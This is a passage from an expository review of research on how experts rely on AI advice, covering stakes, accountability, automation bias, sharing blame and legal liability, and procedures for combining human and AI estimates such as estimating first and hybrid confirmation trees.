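For the same reason, the rate at which people accept advice is a poor measure of whether an incentive has worked. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead evaluates reliance by its effect on the payoff from people's decisions. In the table, the experts in the third and last rows differ by only 10 in the number of answers they accept (70 and 80 respectively), but by 22 in the number of correct decisions they make.

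### Consequences for other people

Higher stakes can change a decision without changing the estimate behind it. Suppose a GP has seen an AI's risk score and settles on a 3% chance that a patient has cancer. If missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the GP should refer patients whose risk is above 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%, which rules out this patient. If missing a cancer is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1% and the GP should refer. The GP gives the AI's score the same weight in both cases. A researcher who recorded only referrals might wrongly conclude that higher stakes had made the GP distrust a reassuring score.

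Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, make a similar point about intelligence analysts who judge whether countries are developing nuclear weapons. Three analysts may be equally good at telling real weapons programmes from harmless activity but require different amounts of evidence before they raise the alarm. Pressure to avoid missing a programme will lead to more false alarms without making the analysts any better at telling the two apart. Tetlock and Mellers also say that analysts might defend exaggerating a danger by arguing that underestimating it would have been much worse. A GP who thought this way might report a 10% risk when they believed it was 3%, and would then appear to have given the AI's low score too little weight.

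High stakes can also make checking worthwhile. If an expert has to check 100 cases to catch one error, checking makes sense when that error would do enough harm to justify the effort of 100 checks. But if the expert can't recognise errors even after checking, the checks are a waste of time however serious the errors are.

There is less evidence on consequences for others than on payment. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) ran an experiment with real payments in which people relied too much on AI advice, even when it contradicted their own judgment and other information they had. This often harmed other people as well as themselves. Overreliance can persist even when it harms others, though it might have been worse if no one else had been affected. An experiment with real money provides little evidence about the effect of stakes if every participant faces the same amount, as in the donation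 decisions studied by Maier and colleagues.

Researchers can't ethically vary the harm that real patients suffer. They can tell doctors that some cases are more serious than others, but doctors may not treat an imaginary patient's death as they would a real one. Comparing serious and minor cases in hospital records wouldn't solve the problem either, because serious cases often differ from minor ones in how difficult they are and how accurate the AI is.

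### When accountability encourages careful thought

Having to answer for a decision can make people think more carefully, but the effect depends on the kind of accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large body of research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They found that accountability is most likely to encourage self-critical thought when people learn about it before they form an opinion, don't know what their audience thinks, and expect questions about how they reached their decision. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people should also respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

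These conditions matter because they remove easier ways to satisfy the audience. If a pathologist knows that the head of department trusts the AI, they can easily give an acceptable answer by agreeing with it. If they must explain the decision to colleagues whose views they don't know, they have to consider objections from both sides. If they learn only after signing the report that they must explain it, they may look for reasons to defend the estimate instead of reconsidering it.

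*Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which advertising professionals took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to, rather than the most accurate information. An expert who is accountable to an employer with strong views for or against AI may respond in a similar way.

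Tetlock and Mellers cite studies in which accountability improved the calibration of people's probability estimates and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. In other studies, it made people more easily distracted by information of little value. Someone who expects questions may want to show that they considered everything, including things they should have ignored. For example, if AI software analysed the wrong part of a slide, its estimate would deserve no weight, but a pathologist who has to explain their own estimate might still feel obliged to take it into account. Nobody seems to have tested this with experts and AI.

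### Accountability for process and for outcomes

An employer can hold experts accountable for how they decide or for how their decisions turn out. Laboratory research generally favoured process accountability, because responsibility for results can make people anxious and defensive. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) questioned this conclusion after comparing the two kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament.

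Researchers randomly assigned 1,850 people to be accountable for process, outcomes or both. Participants forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could update their forecasts as often as they liked. Everyone in the main comparison received the same training. The researchers scored the outcome group only on accuracy. Half of the process group's score depended on activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts and including links to sources. The other half depended on how useful other forecasters found the group's written reasons.

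The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and calculated Brier scores on the scale where an answer of 50% scores 0.5 and lower scores are better. The group accountable for outcomes scored 0.277, the group accountable for process scored 0.330, and the group accountable for both scored 0.297. The gap between the outcome and process groups grew over time. But forecasters accountable for process shared knowledge more effectively, and their explanations made readers more accurate.

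The outcome group's lead may partly reflect better feedback. Its members received accuracy scores whenever a question was settled, while the process group learned the outcomes but received detailed accuracy scores only at the end. The process scores also rewarded activity that forecasters could increase without forecasting better. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that another form of process accountability might have produced different results.

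The researchers also report a much worse score for forecasters with no accountability (0.411) than for an outcome-accountable comparison group (0.282). But they recruited the unaccountable forecasters differently and gave them no feedback, so accountability may not explain the whole difference. They did not test AI advice in any condition.

Outcome accountability is hard to apply to many expert decisions because results take years to appear or depend heavily on luck. Suppose one pathologist is right in 84% of cases in the long run and another in 80%. After 100 cases each, the better pathologist would have the worse record about one time in five. A manager who judged them on a single case would often criticise a sensible decision to follow the AI or praise a lucky decision to reject it.

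Tetlock and Mellers warn that people can improve their accuracy scores by taking on easier questions, and that process accountability can turn into a bureaucratic ritual. For instance, a hospital might require doctors to explain in writing whenever they disagree with its AI. This could expose careless disagreement, but it also makes agreeing less work than disagreeing, so doctors might follow the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. Requiring reasons for a random sample of decisions, whether or not the doctor agreed with the AI, wouldn't favour either choice in this way.

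### Accountability and automation errors

Research on automated flight aids gives more direct evidence about accountability and machine advice. In one study, described in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

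The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of these six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. On another six occasions, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.9 times on average. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

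The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its reliability does not explain their mistakes. Unlike the students who guessed about Jupiter, they could have found the right answer by looking at the instruments. Greater effort should therefore help in this task if people use it to check the instruments.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as responding quickly, did not have the same benefit. Someone who has to justify a slow response has a reason to accept the aid's recommendation without checking it. Holding radiologists accountable for how many scans they read per hour may likewise make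 them less likely to catch an AI's mistakes.

It is less clear whether this carries over to professionals. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found less automation bias among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, studied professional pilots who flew simulated flights with computerised cockpits. Assigning pilots different accountability demands had no significant effect on their performance, but those who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

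That difference may not be an effect of accountability, because careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. The assigned demands may also have added little to the responsibility pilots already felt. In a study of hiring with AI described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, reminding users that they were responsible for the final decision didn't help either. Replacing a single overall score with ratings on several factors did help, and it gave users something specific to check.

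Wilkins notes in a thesis that there is surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation. The experiments with payments and current AI systems mostly used students or online participants, while the pilots used much simpler automation. Researchers could test whether accountability makes experts more selective by randomly assigning radiologists to explain some of their decisions to colleagues whose views they don't know, then comparing how often the radiologists reject right and wrong AI output. If they rejected more of both, accountability would have made them warier of the AI without making them better at spotting its errors.

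## Following AI advice to share the blame

A doctor who follows an AI's advice may be easier to defend if the treatment goes wrong, because others can see that the software recommended it. This gives the doctor a reason to follow the advice whether or not it is right.

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, used human advisors to try to separate the wish to share blame from the wish to be accurate. They gave people low, medium or high levels of training on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others. In the test that followed, participants no longer got feedback but could take advice. They took more of it from advisors with more experience than themselves, and the amount depended on the difference in experience. People who want to improve their judgments would do the same.

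Someone who cared only about accuracy would give equally good advice the same weight whether or not the judgment was important. But Harvey and Fischer found that experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, and concluded that they were sharing responsibility when a mistake would be more serious.

They also found that experienced participants took some advice from novices, and attributed this to a reluctance to reject help completely. Taking the advice may simply have been sensible, because even a much less accurate advisor's estimate deserves some weight if the two people's errors are independent.

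Another possible explanation for the effect of importance is that people thought harder about important judgments and so corrected their usual tendency to give advice too little weight. Performance pay had a similar effect on the Airbnb price estimates, where there was little blame to share. A cleaner test would keep the importance the same and vary whether anyone else could find out what the advisor had recommended, since advice that nobody else knows about can improve a judgment but can't protect the judge from other people's criticism.

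Applied to AI, the argument that people follow advice to share the blame depends on three claims:

1. Observers blame a person less for a bad outcome if the person followed AI advice.
2. Decision-makers expect this.
3. The expectation changes what they choose, apart from any belief that the AI is right.

### Whether observers blame people less

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested the first claim with a representative sample of 2,000 US adults acting as potential jurors. Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. Legal scholars had argued that following nonstandard AI advice would increase a physician's liability.

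Physicians who accepted advice to give standard care faced less liability than those who rejected it. This comparison alone doesn't show that the AI's advice mattered, because the physicians who rejected it also departed from usual practice. But when the AI recommended nonstandard care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care did not get similar protection. Participants therefore seem to have considered what the AI recommended as well as what doctors usually do.

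These were American lay people, but in some countries' legal systems court-appointed experts determine liability instead. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) extended the research to such systems in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* and also concluded that following AI advice can reduce liability. Sara Gerke, a law professor, is more cautious. She told Medical Economics (2025) that for now the safest way to use AI is to confirm one's own judgment, though jurors may come to see following AI advice as the reasonable choice.

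In these experiments, participants only said what they thought of a physician. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) let people impose a real penalty. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice, written by GPT-4 or a person, that encouraged one of the two choices. Another 633 people could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent.

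| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| To choose selfishly | 4.34 |
| To choose generously | 6.12 |

Selfish decision-makers who had followed advice therefore lost about three points less than those who had received none, and those who had ignored generous advice lost about two points more. Whether the advice came from the AI or a person made almost no difference. After selfish advice, for example, the averages were 4.33 and 4.35.

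The effect of advice may be smaller outside the experiment. Each participant judged all ten combinations of advice and behaviour and had to answer questions about the advice before each punishment, so the advice was hard to overlook. People may also treat selfishness differently from an honest mistake, such as a wrong diagnosis.

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 participants at a German university solve logic puzzles and then decide whose answers would determine another participant's payment. They could use their own answers or delegate the task, to another participant in one group and to an algorithm in the other. The algorithm performed as well as the participants. The people affected could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and said in advance what they would do after a success or a failure.

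Even after a failure, participants would give an average of €1.30 to someone who had delegated to an algorithm, compared with €0.85 to someone whose own answer was wrong. When the choice was between delegating to another person and answering alone, the amounts were €0.83 and €0.73. Only the first gap was statistically significant, and Feier and colleagues conclude that it is easier to avoid punishment by delegating to a machine than to a person. To support that conclusion, the gap of about 44 cents has to be reliably larger than the gap of about 10 cents. Judging from their *p*-values, the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance (*p* is about 0.2).

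There is fairly good evidence that people judge a bad decision less harshly when it followed advice, but little evidence that AI advice protects the decision-maker from blame better than human advice does.

### Overriding an AI that was right

An expert who ignores good AI advice may be blamed more than one who had no AI advice. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. According to Medicine@Brown (2025), half of the participants sided with the patient when the abnormality was a brain bleed and an AI had missed it too. Notably more did so when the AI had found the bleed than when it had missed it or when no AI was used.

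The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Participants may have thought that the AI's warning made the bleed easier to find, which is reasonable if such warnings are usually right. But suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only ten show a bleed. A radiologist who correctly dismisses the 90 false alarms and wrongly dismisses one real bleed has been right in 90 of 91 disagreements with the AI, but a jury would hear only about the missed bleed.

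Information about the AI's errors can change people's verdicts. Bernstein and colleagues told some participants the AI's false omission rate, which is how often scans the AI clears turn out to be abnormal. Among participants who read that both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, a third of those told the rate sided with the patient, compared with half of those who weren't.

Mock jurors also blamed a radiologist less when a second reading gave visible evidence of care. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a later study by some of the same researchers, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault after a single reading, compared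 with 53% after two, even though the second reading did not prevent the injury.

These results may not predict real verdicts. The participants judged a short account of a case, while real jurors hear from lawyers and expert witnesses and then discuss the case with each other. A radiologist's lawyer could explain how many false alarms the AI produces, and the patient's lawyer could argue that a careful radiologist would have checked this alarm.

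### What decision-makers expect

Some doctors worry about the legal risk of overriding AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, 21 (32%) worried about their legal position when they overrode the software. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* in psychiatry were wary of the legal risks of departing from an AI's recommendation, and one worried about defending a decision in court if something went wrong.

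Wariness about overriding AI can fade with use. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of a tool that prioritises chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service, reports that some radiologists were slightly wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. They could see the patient's history and earlier images, while the software judged each X-ray in isolation. Their confidence may be justified, but a few months without a complaint would also reassure radiologists who had underestimated the risk of overriding it.

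People may also expect less protection from blame when they follow an AI than when they follow a person. Leib and colleagues cite research by Aschauer and colleagues (2023) in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advice to algorithmic advice. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) reports that relying on AI evoked more regret than relying on human advice, and that going against the norm increased regret. An expert whose colleagues all use an AI may therefore feel safer following it than one whose colleagues distrust it.

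Participants in the puzzle experiment did not seem to expect any advantage from using a machine. They delegated to the algorithm 56% of the time and to a person 46% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were more likely to delegate if they thought they had made many mistakes, so they seem to have been trying to help the person whose payment was at stake. But with only 149 participants, the true difference could be anything from slightly in favor of the person to about 26 percentage points in favor of the algorithm.

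### Whether blame changes choices

People can feel less responsible without acting differently. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) had participants choose between an equal split, which gave everyone €10, and a selfish one, which gave the decision-makers €12 and another person €2. Some decided alone, some with another person, and some with a computer that chose the selfish split as often as people in an earlier session had. When two parties decided, the selfish split took effect only if both chose it.

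On a scale from 0 to 100, people who decided with another person felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome than people who decided alone, and those who decided with the computer felt about 16 points less responsible. Both groups were partly right, because neither party could bring about the selfish split without the other. Guilt and the share of selfish choices did not differ significantly between the groups, but each group had only about 60 active decision-makers, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

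Other experiments found larger changes in behaviour. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, people cheated more when they delegated a task to a machine, and over 80% cheated when they only had to give the machine a goal. They gained money by cheating, though, so this is weak evidence about experts who want protection from blame for an honest mistake.

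Elections offer a more realistic test because they temporarily increase public scrutiny of judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions and found that, shortly before competitive partisan elections, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the elections, and the rates at which released defendants missed court or committed new offences changed little.

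The judges probably followed the algorithm more in the weeks before an election because they were under scrutiny, not because they briefly trusted it more. But they may have wanted to look tough on crime rather than share blame with the algorithm. Researchers could distinguish these motives by looking at defendants whom the algorithm recommends releasing. Before an election, a judge who wanted to share blame would follow those recommendations more often, while a judge who wanted to look tough would follow them less often.

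### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

To show that people follow a recommendation for reasons other than its accuracy, researchers need a setting where the recommendation adds no new information. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found one in Kentucky, where judges decide over the phone whether an arrested person must post money to leave jail. A court employee describes the case and can mention a risk level of low, moderate or high from a points-based checklist. In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but the way risk levels were calculated stayed the same.

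In a dataset of about 131,000 cases, the recommendation raised release without money bail by 15 percentage points, from 31%, for people at low or moderate risk compared with those at high risk. It should have had no effect if recommendations influenced judges only by informing them about risk.

Part of the rise occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimated how often they had used it before the law by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. A "low" label raised release without money bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright found that the recommendation raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points from 16% for people near the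 boundary between moderate and high risk, a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

The recommendation also affected decisions when judges learned almost nothing new from the risk level. For people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the criticism a judge would face for a visible mistake. Suppose a judge receives 10 units of public criticism for releasing someone who then commits a crime, and 1 unit for keeping someone in jail. Half of the people who receive money bail can't pay it and stay in jail, so requiring it brings an average of 0.5 units. The judge will require money whenever the risk of a crime is above 5%, because at 5% the expected criticism for releasing the person is also 0.5 units (10 × 0.05). If the recommendation halves the criticism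 for a crime to 5 units, the threshold rises to 10%. The judge will now release a person with an 8% risk, even though the judge's estimate of that risk hasn't changed.

The results fit this explanation, but Albright did not measure the judges' fear of criticism. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so judges may have followed it because they respected the law or because it changed their view of how much risk was acceptable. Judges who did not follow it also had to give a reason, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The study is therefore good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without changing predictions, and weaker evidence that judges wanted to share the blame.

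Judges still required money bail in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia found little or no effect on incarceration rates, with large differences between judges. This doesn't necessarily contradict Albright's result, which concerns only the first bail decision.

In Kentucky, the effect on blame, if there was one, made judges more lenient, so it could correct excessive caution in a profession where one kind of mistake attracts much more criticism than another. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this kind of effect, in which a recommendation changes what a decision-maker wants to do as well as what they believe. According to Albright, such recommendations could bring the decision-maker's incentives closer to society's.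 This depends on whether the designers have chosen a good threshold.

### The moral crumple zone

A person who works with an AI may also take the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such people "moral crumple zones" because they protect the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

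A radiologist can have the final say and still have responsibility without much control. The hospital chooses the software, the developer decides how readily it raises an alarm, and a manager may decide how many scans the radiologist has to read in a shift. A radiologist who has one minute to check an alarm that needs five can override it, but can't check it properly first.

One physician interviewed about AI in psychiatry said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault". Some experimental evidence supports this view. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, participants considered selfish decision-makers more responsible after AI advice than after human advice, although they punished them equally in both cases. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people thought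 AI assistants shared responsibility with their users, but gave active assistants more credit than blame.

In the puzzle experiment, by contrast, people were more lenient when an algorithm had failed. But the participants who delegated had handed over the whole task and could not correct the algorithm's answer. Observers may be less forgiving when someone was supposed to supervise the machine. This is uncertain, because Feier and colleagues also cite studies in which people who monitored an AI received less blame than people who worked alone.

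Experts who take most of the blame for bad outcomes when working with an AI, known as moral crumple zones, can still have a reason to follow its advice, because doing so may reduce their share of the blame. For example, a doctor might receive 80% of the blame for a bad outcome after following the AI, but all of it after overriding the AI.

### When the safer choice for the doctor harms patients

Suppose an AI recommends a treatment that would harm 12 of 100 similar patients. The doctor knows something about these patients that the AI doesn't, and correctly believes that another treatment would harm only eight. For each patient harmed, the chance that a court holds the doctor liable is 25% if the doctor followed the AI and 50% if the doctor overrode it.

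| Doctor's choice | Patients harmed | Chance of liability for each | Expected findings of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | 12 | 25% | 3 |
| Override the AI | 8 | 50% | 4 |

The doctor is legally safer following the AI, although this harms four more patients. Without an AI recommendation, the chance of liability might be 40% for either treatment. The doctor would then expect 4.8 findings of liability with the first treatment and 3.2 with the second, and would have no reason to choose the worse one.

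Overriding the AI doubles the doctor's chance of liability, so it is safer for the doctor only if the alternative would harm fewer than half as many patients, which here means fewer than six. If the alternative would harm between six and 12, the doctor's interests conflict with the patients'.

Unlike experts who don't notice that an AI has influenced them, the doctor knew that the AI's recommendation was worse. Teaching the doctor to recognise the AI's errors would therefore not help. A researcher who saw only the final choice might wrongly conclude that the doctor trusted the AI too much. To detect when doctors follow AI advice to share the blame, researchers could ask them privately which treatment they think is better, then compare their answers with their official choices.

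The same fear of liability can protect patients if the doctor's preferred treatment is worse than the doctor thinks. If that treatment would harm 16 patients instead of eight, following the AI out of fear spares four. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of judges making bail decisions did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random.

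Suppose ten doctors each treat 100 such patients, and all want to override the AI, whose advice would harm 12 of each doctor's patients. One doctor is right to override it, because the alternative would harm only eight. The other nine are wrong, because their alternatives would harm 16 patients per doctor. If fear of liability makes all ten follow the AI, doing so spares 36 patients and harms four others. If seven of the ten were right, following the AI would harm 28 patients and spare only 12.

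## Ways to use AI estimates while keeping human judgment independent

An employer can decide when experts see an AI's estimate, what information comes with it, and who combines it with the expert's own estimate. Some procedures leave the expert to weigh the two estimates and try to help them do it better. Others collect the estimates separately and use a rule or a second person to reach the final estimate.

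### Estimating before seeing the AI

The simplest procedure is to record the expert's estimate before showing them the AI's. The AI's answer for that case then can't have influenced the expert's, so the two together contain more information than if the expert had seen the AI's first. The employer also learns how accurate the expert is alone, which it needs to know to decide how much weight to give the AI. This may add little time. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022), a clinical imaging experiment, found that requiring a provisional decision did not make participants spend longer on the task.

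The drawback of answering first is that people may become attached to their answer. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of user reviews influenced readers most when they came before the reviews. Readers who had already seen the reviews often didn't revise their opinion, though they also had less reason to. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 participants who had answered first. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after allowing for whether the person's own answer was right. Someone with an even chance of switching would have a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. But this doesn't show that answering first made anyone more confident.

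Direct comparisons have found little difference between seeing the AI's advice before and after making an estimate. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, found that clinicians who used a customised chatbot as a first opinion scored 9.9 percentage points higher on diagnosis than clinicians with conventional resources. Those who used it as a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher, and the gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance. Introzzi (2025), in *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, found similar accuracy gains and similar reliance whether the AI's advice came with the task or after a first estimate. But these averages may hide the main benefit of estimating first. Relying on an AI does little harm when it is right, so an independent estimate matters mostly when the AI is wrong.

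### Making people stop and think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they followed an AI. People had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the AI's suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants, recruited online, had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

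| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection reduced overreliance, but people still followed almost half of the wrong suggestions, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the figures, their accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. There were three times as many of these questions as ones the AI got wrong, so the loss cancelled most of the gain from following fewer wrong suggestions. The three methods did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer estimating first to a simple delay.

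Participants found the versions with forced reflection more complex, and those who liked or trusted a version more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. An employer that chooses software by how much its staff like it could therefore end up with the version whose errors they are least likely to catch. The benefit of forced reflection was also larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, they chose the best complete replacement 11% of the time with forced reflection and 2% without it. For other people the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

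Giving people more time after the AI's answer appears might also help. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this in the experiments on student results that Collins criticised. In the first experiment, 47 people had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each prediction and could not move on early. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's predictions. People disagreed with these 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other 28 about 10% of the time however long they had, although seven of those were also wrong. Extra time seems to have helped people catch only the errors they knew enough to recognise.

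Rastogi and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in anchoring. But people given 25 seconds can also read more of the facts about a student, which would help them even if the AI's answer did not influence them. Röseler and colleagues found that time pressure did not affect anchoring, which makes the extra reading time a more plausible explanation.

Because time is limited at work, the second experiment tested whether it helps to spend more of it on cases where the AI's confidence is low. The experiment had 479 participants in five groups. One group of 85 had 25 seconds for each low-confidence case and 10 seconds for each high-confidence case. Their accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 61.5% for people who had about 18 seconds for every case and 61.9% for people who worked without the AI. Reallocating the time did not improve accuracy overall, perhaps because having extra time only on low-confidence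 cases made people distrust the AI in general. They agreed with it less often than the other groups did, even when its confidence was high.

### Showing uncertainty or both sides

Another group in that experiment had the same time limits but also saw a label showing whether the AI's confidence was low or high. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, this group was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for the other groups with AI. That was still well below the 61.8% for people without the AI. No group saw the label without the changed time limits, so the experiment can't isolate the label's effect.

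There is little evidence that changing how AI advice is presented helps people decide which answers to reject. One version of the meal task displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure, but the results did not differ significantly from those with an explanation alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how finely an AI broke down its advice and whether it added a plain-language explanation. These changes affected how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. The AI was right 75% of the time, and overriding it was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

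An AI could also present the best case for each possible answer, which the agent in Anthropic's trial rarely did. There is little evidence on whether this helps. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 16 experimental conditions in which an AI explained its answers. In two of them, the AI classified beer or book reviews as positive or negative and gave grounds for both answers. Across all 16 conditions, explanations did not consistently improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. A current language model could argue each side far more fully, but it might make both sound convincing.

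### When people with AI beat both alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task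 are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

The update covers generative AI and finds similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 2026. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Choosing the better one after seeing the scores also sets the standard slightly too high, since luck can put either one ahead.

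This time, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. Experiments that divided the work between person and AI had better results by both standards. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences among the studies may explain the results. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

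In over 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. If people make that decision poorly, it may be better not to leave it to them.

### Averaging by rule

For numerical estimates, a fixed formula can combine the expert's number with the AI's. If a pathologist records 40%, the AI separately records 60%, and the formula gives the AI a weight of 0.8, the combined estimate is 56%. Because the weight is fixed, it isn't affected by the pathologist's attachment to their own number or by any anchoring on the AI's.

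A rule for combining human and AI estimates needs a human estimate that the AI hasn't influenced. Suppose the rule averages the two, but the pathologist, who initially estimated 40%, has already seen the AI's 60% and moved to 50%. The rule then produces 55%, which gives the AI a weight of 0.75 instead of the intended 0.5.

To estimate the best weight to give the AI, an employer needs past cases with known answers. Without them, equal weights are a reasonable start unless the AI is clearly much more accurate. In their first paper on combining human and AI decisions, Berger and colleagues point out that simple majority votes are surprisingly hard to beat with more sophisticated weighting, which can overfit noise in the data.

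### The hybrid confirmation tree

A yes-or-no decision can't be averaged, so Berger and colleagues propose what they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that answer is final. In this example, the question is whether each of ten slides shows a tumour:

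| Slides | First pathologist | AI | Second pathologist | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Right | Right | Not asked | Right |
| 7 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| 8 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 9 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Not asked | Wrong |

The tree gets eight slides right, compared with seven for the first pathologist and eight for the AI. It takes 13 human judgments instead of 10. Nobody looks again at slide 10, because the pathologist and the AI made the same mistake.

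If people are right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *q* and all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

$$pq + p(1-q)p + (1-p)qp$$

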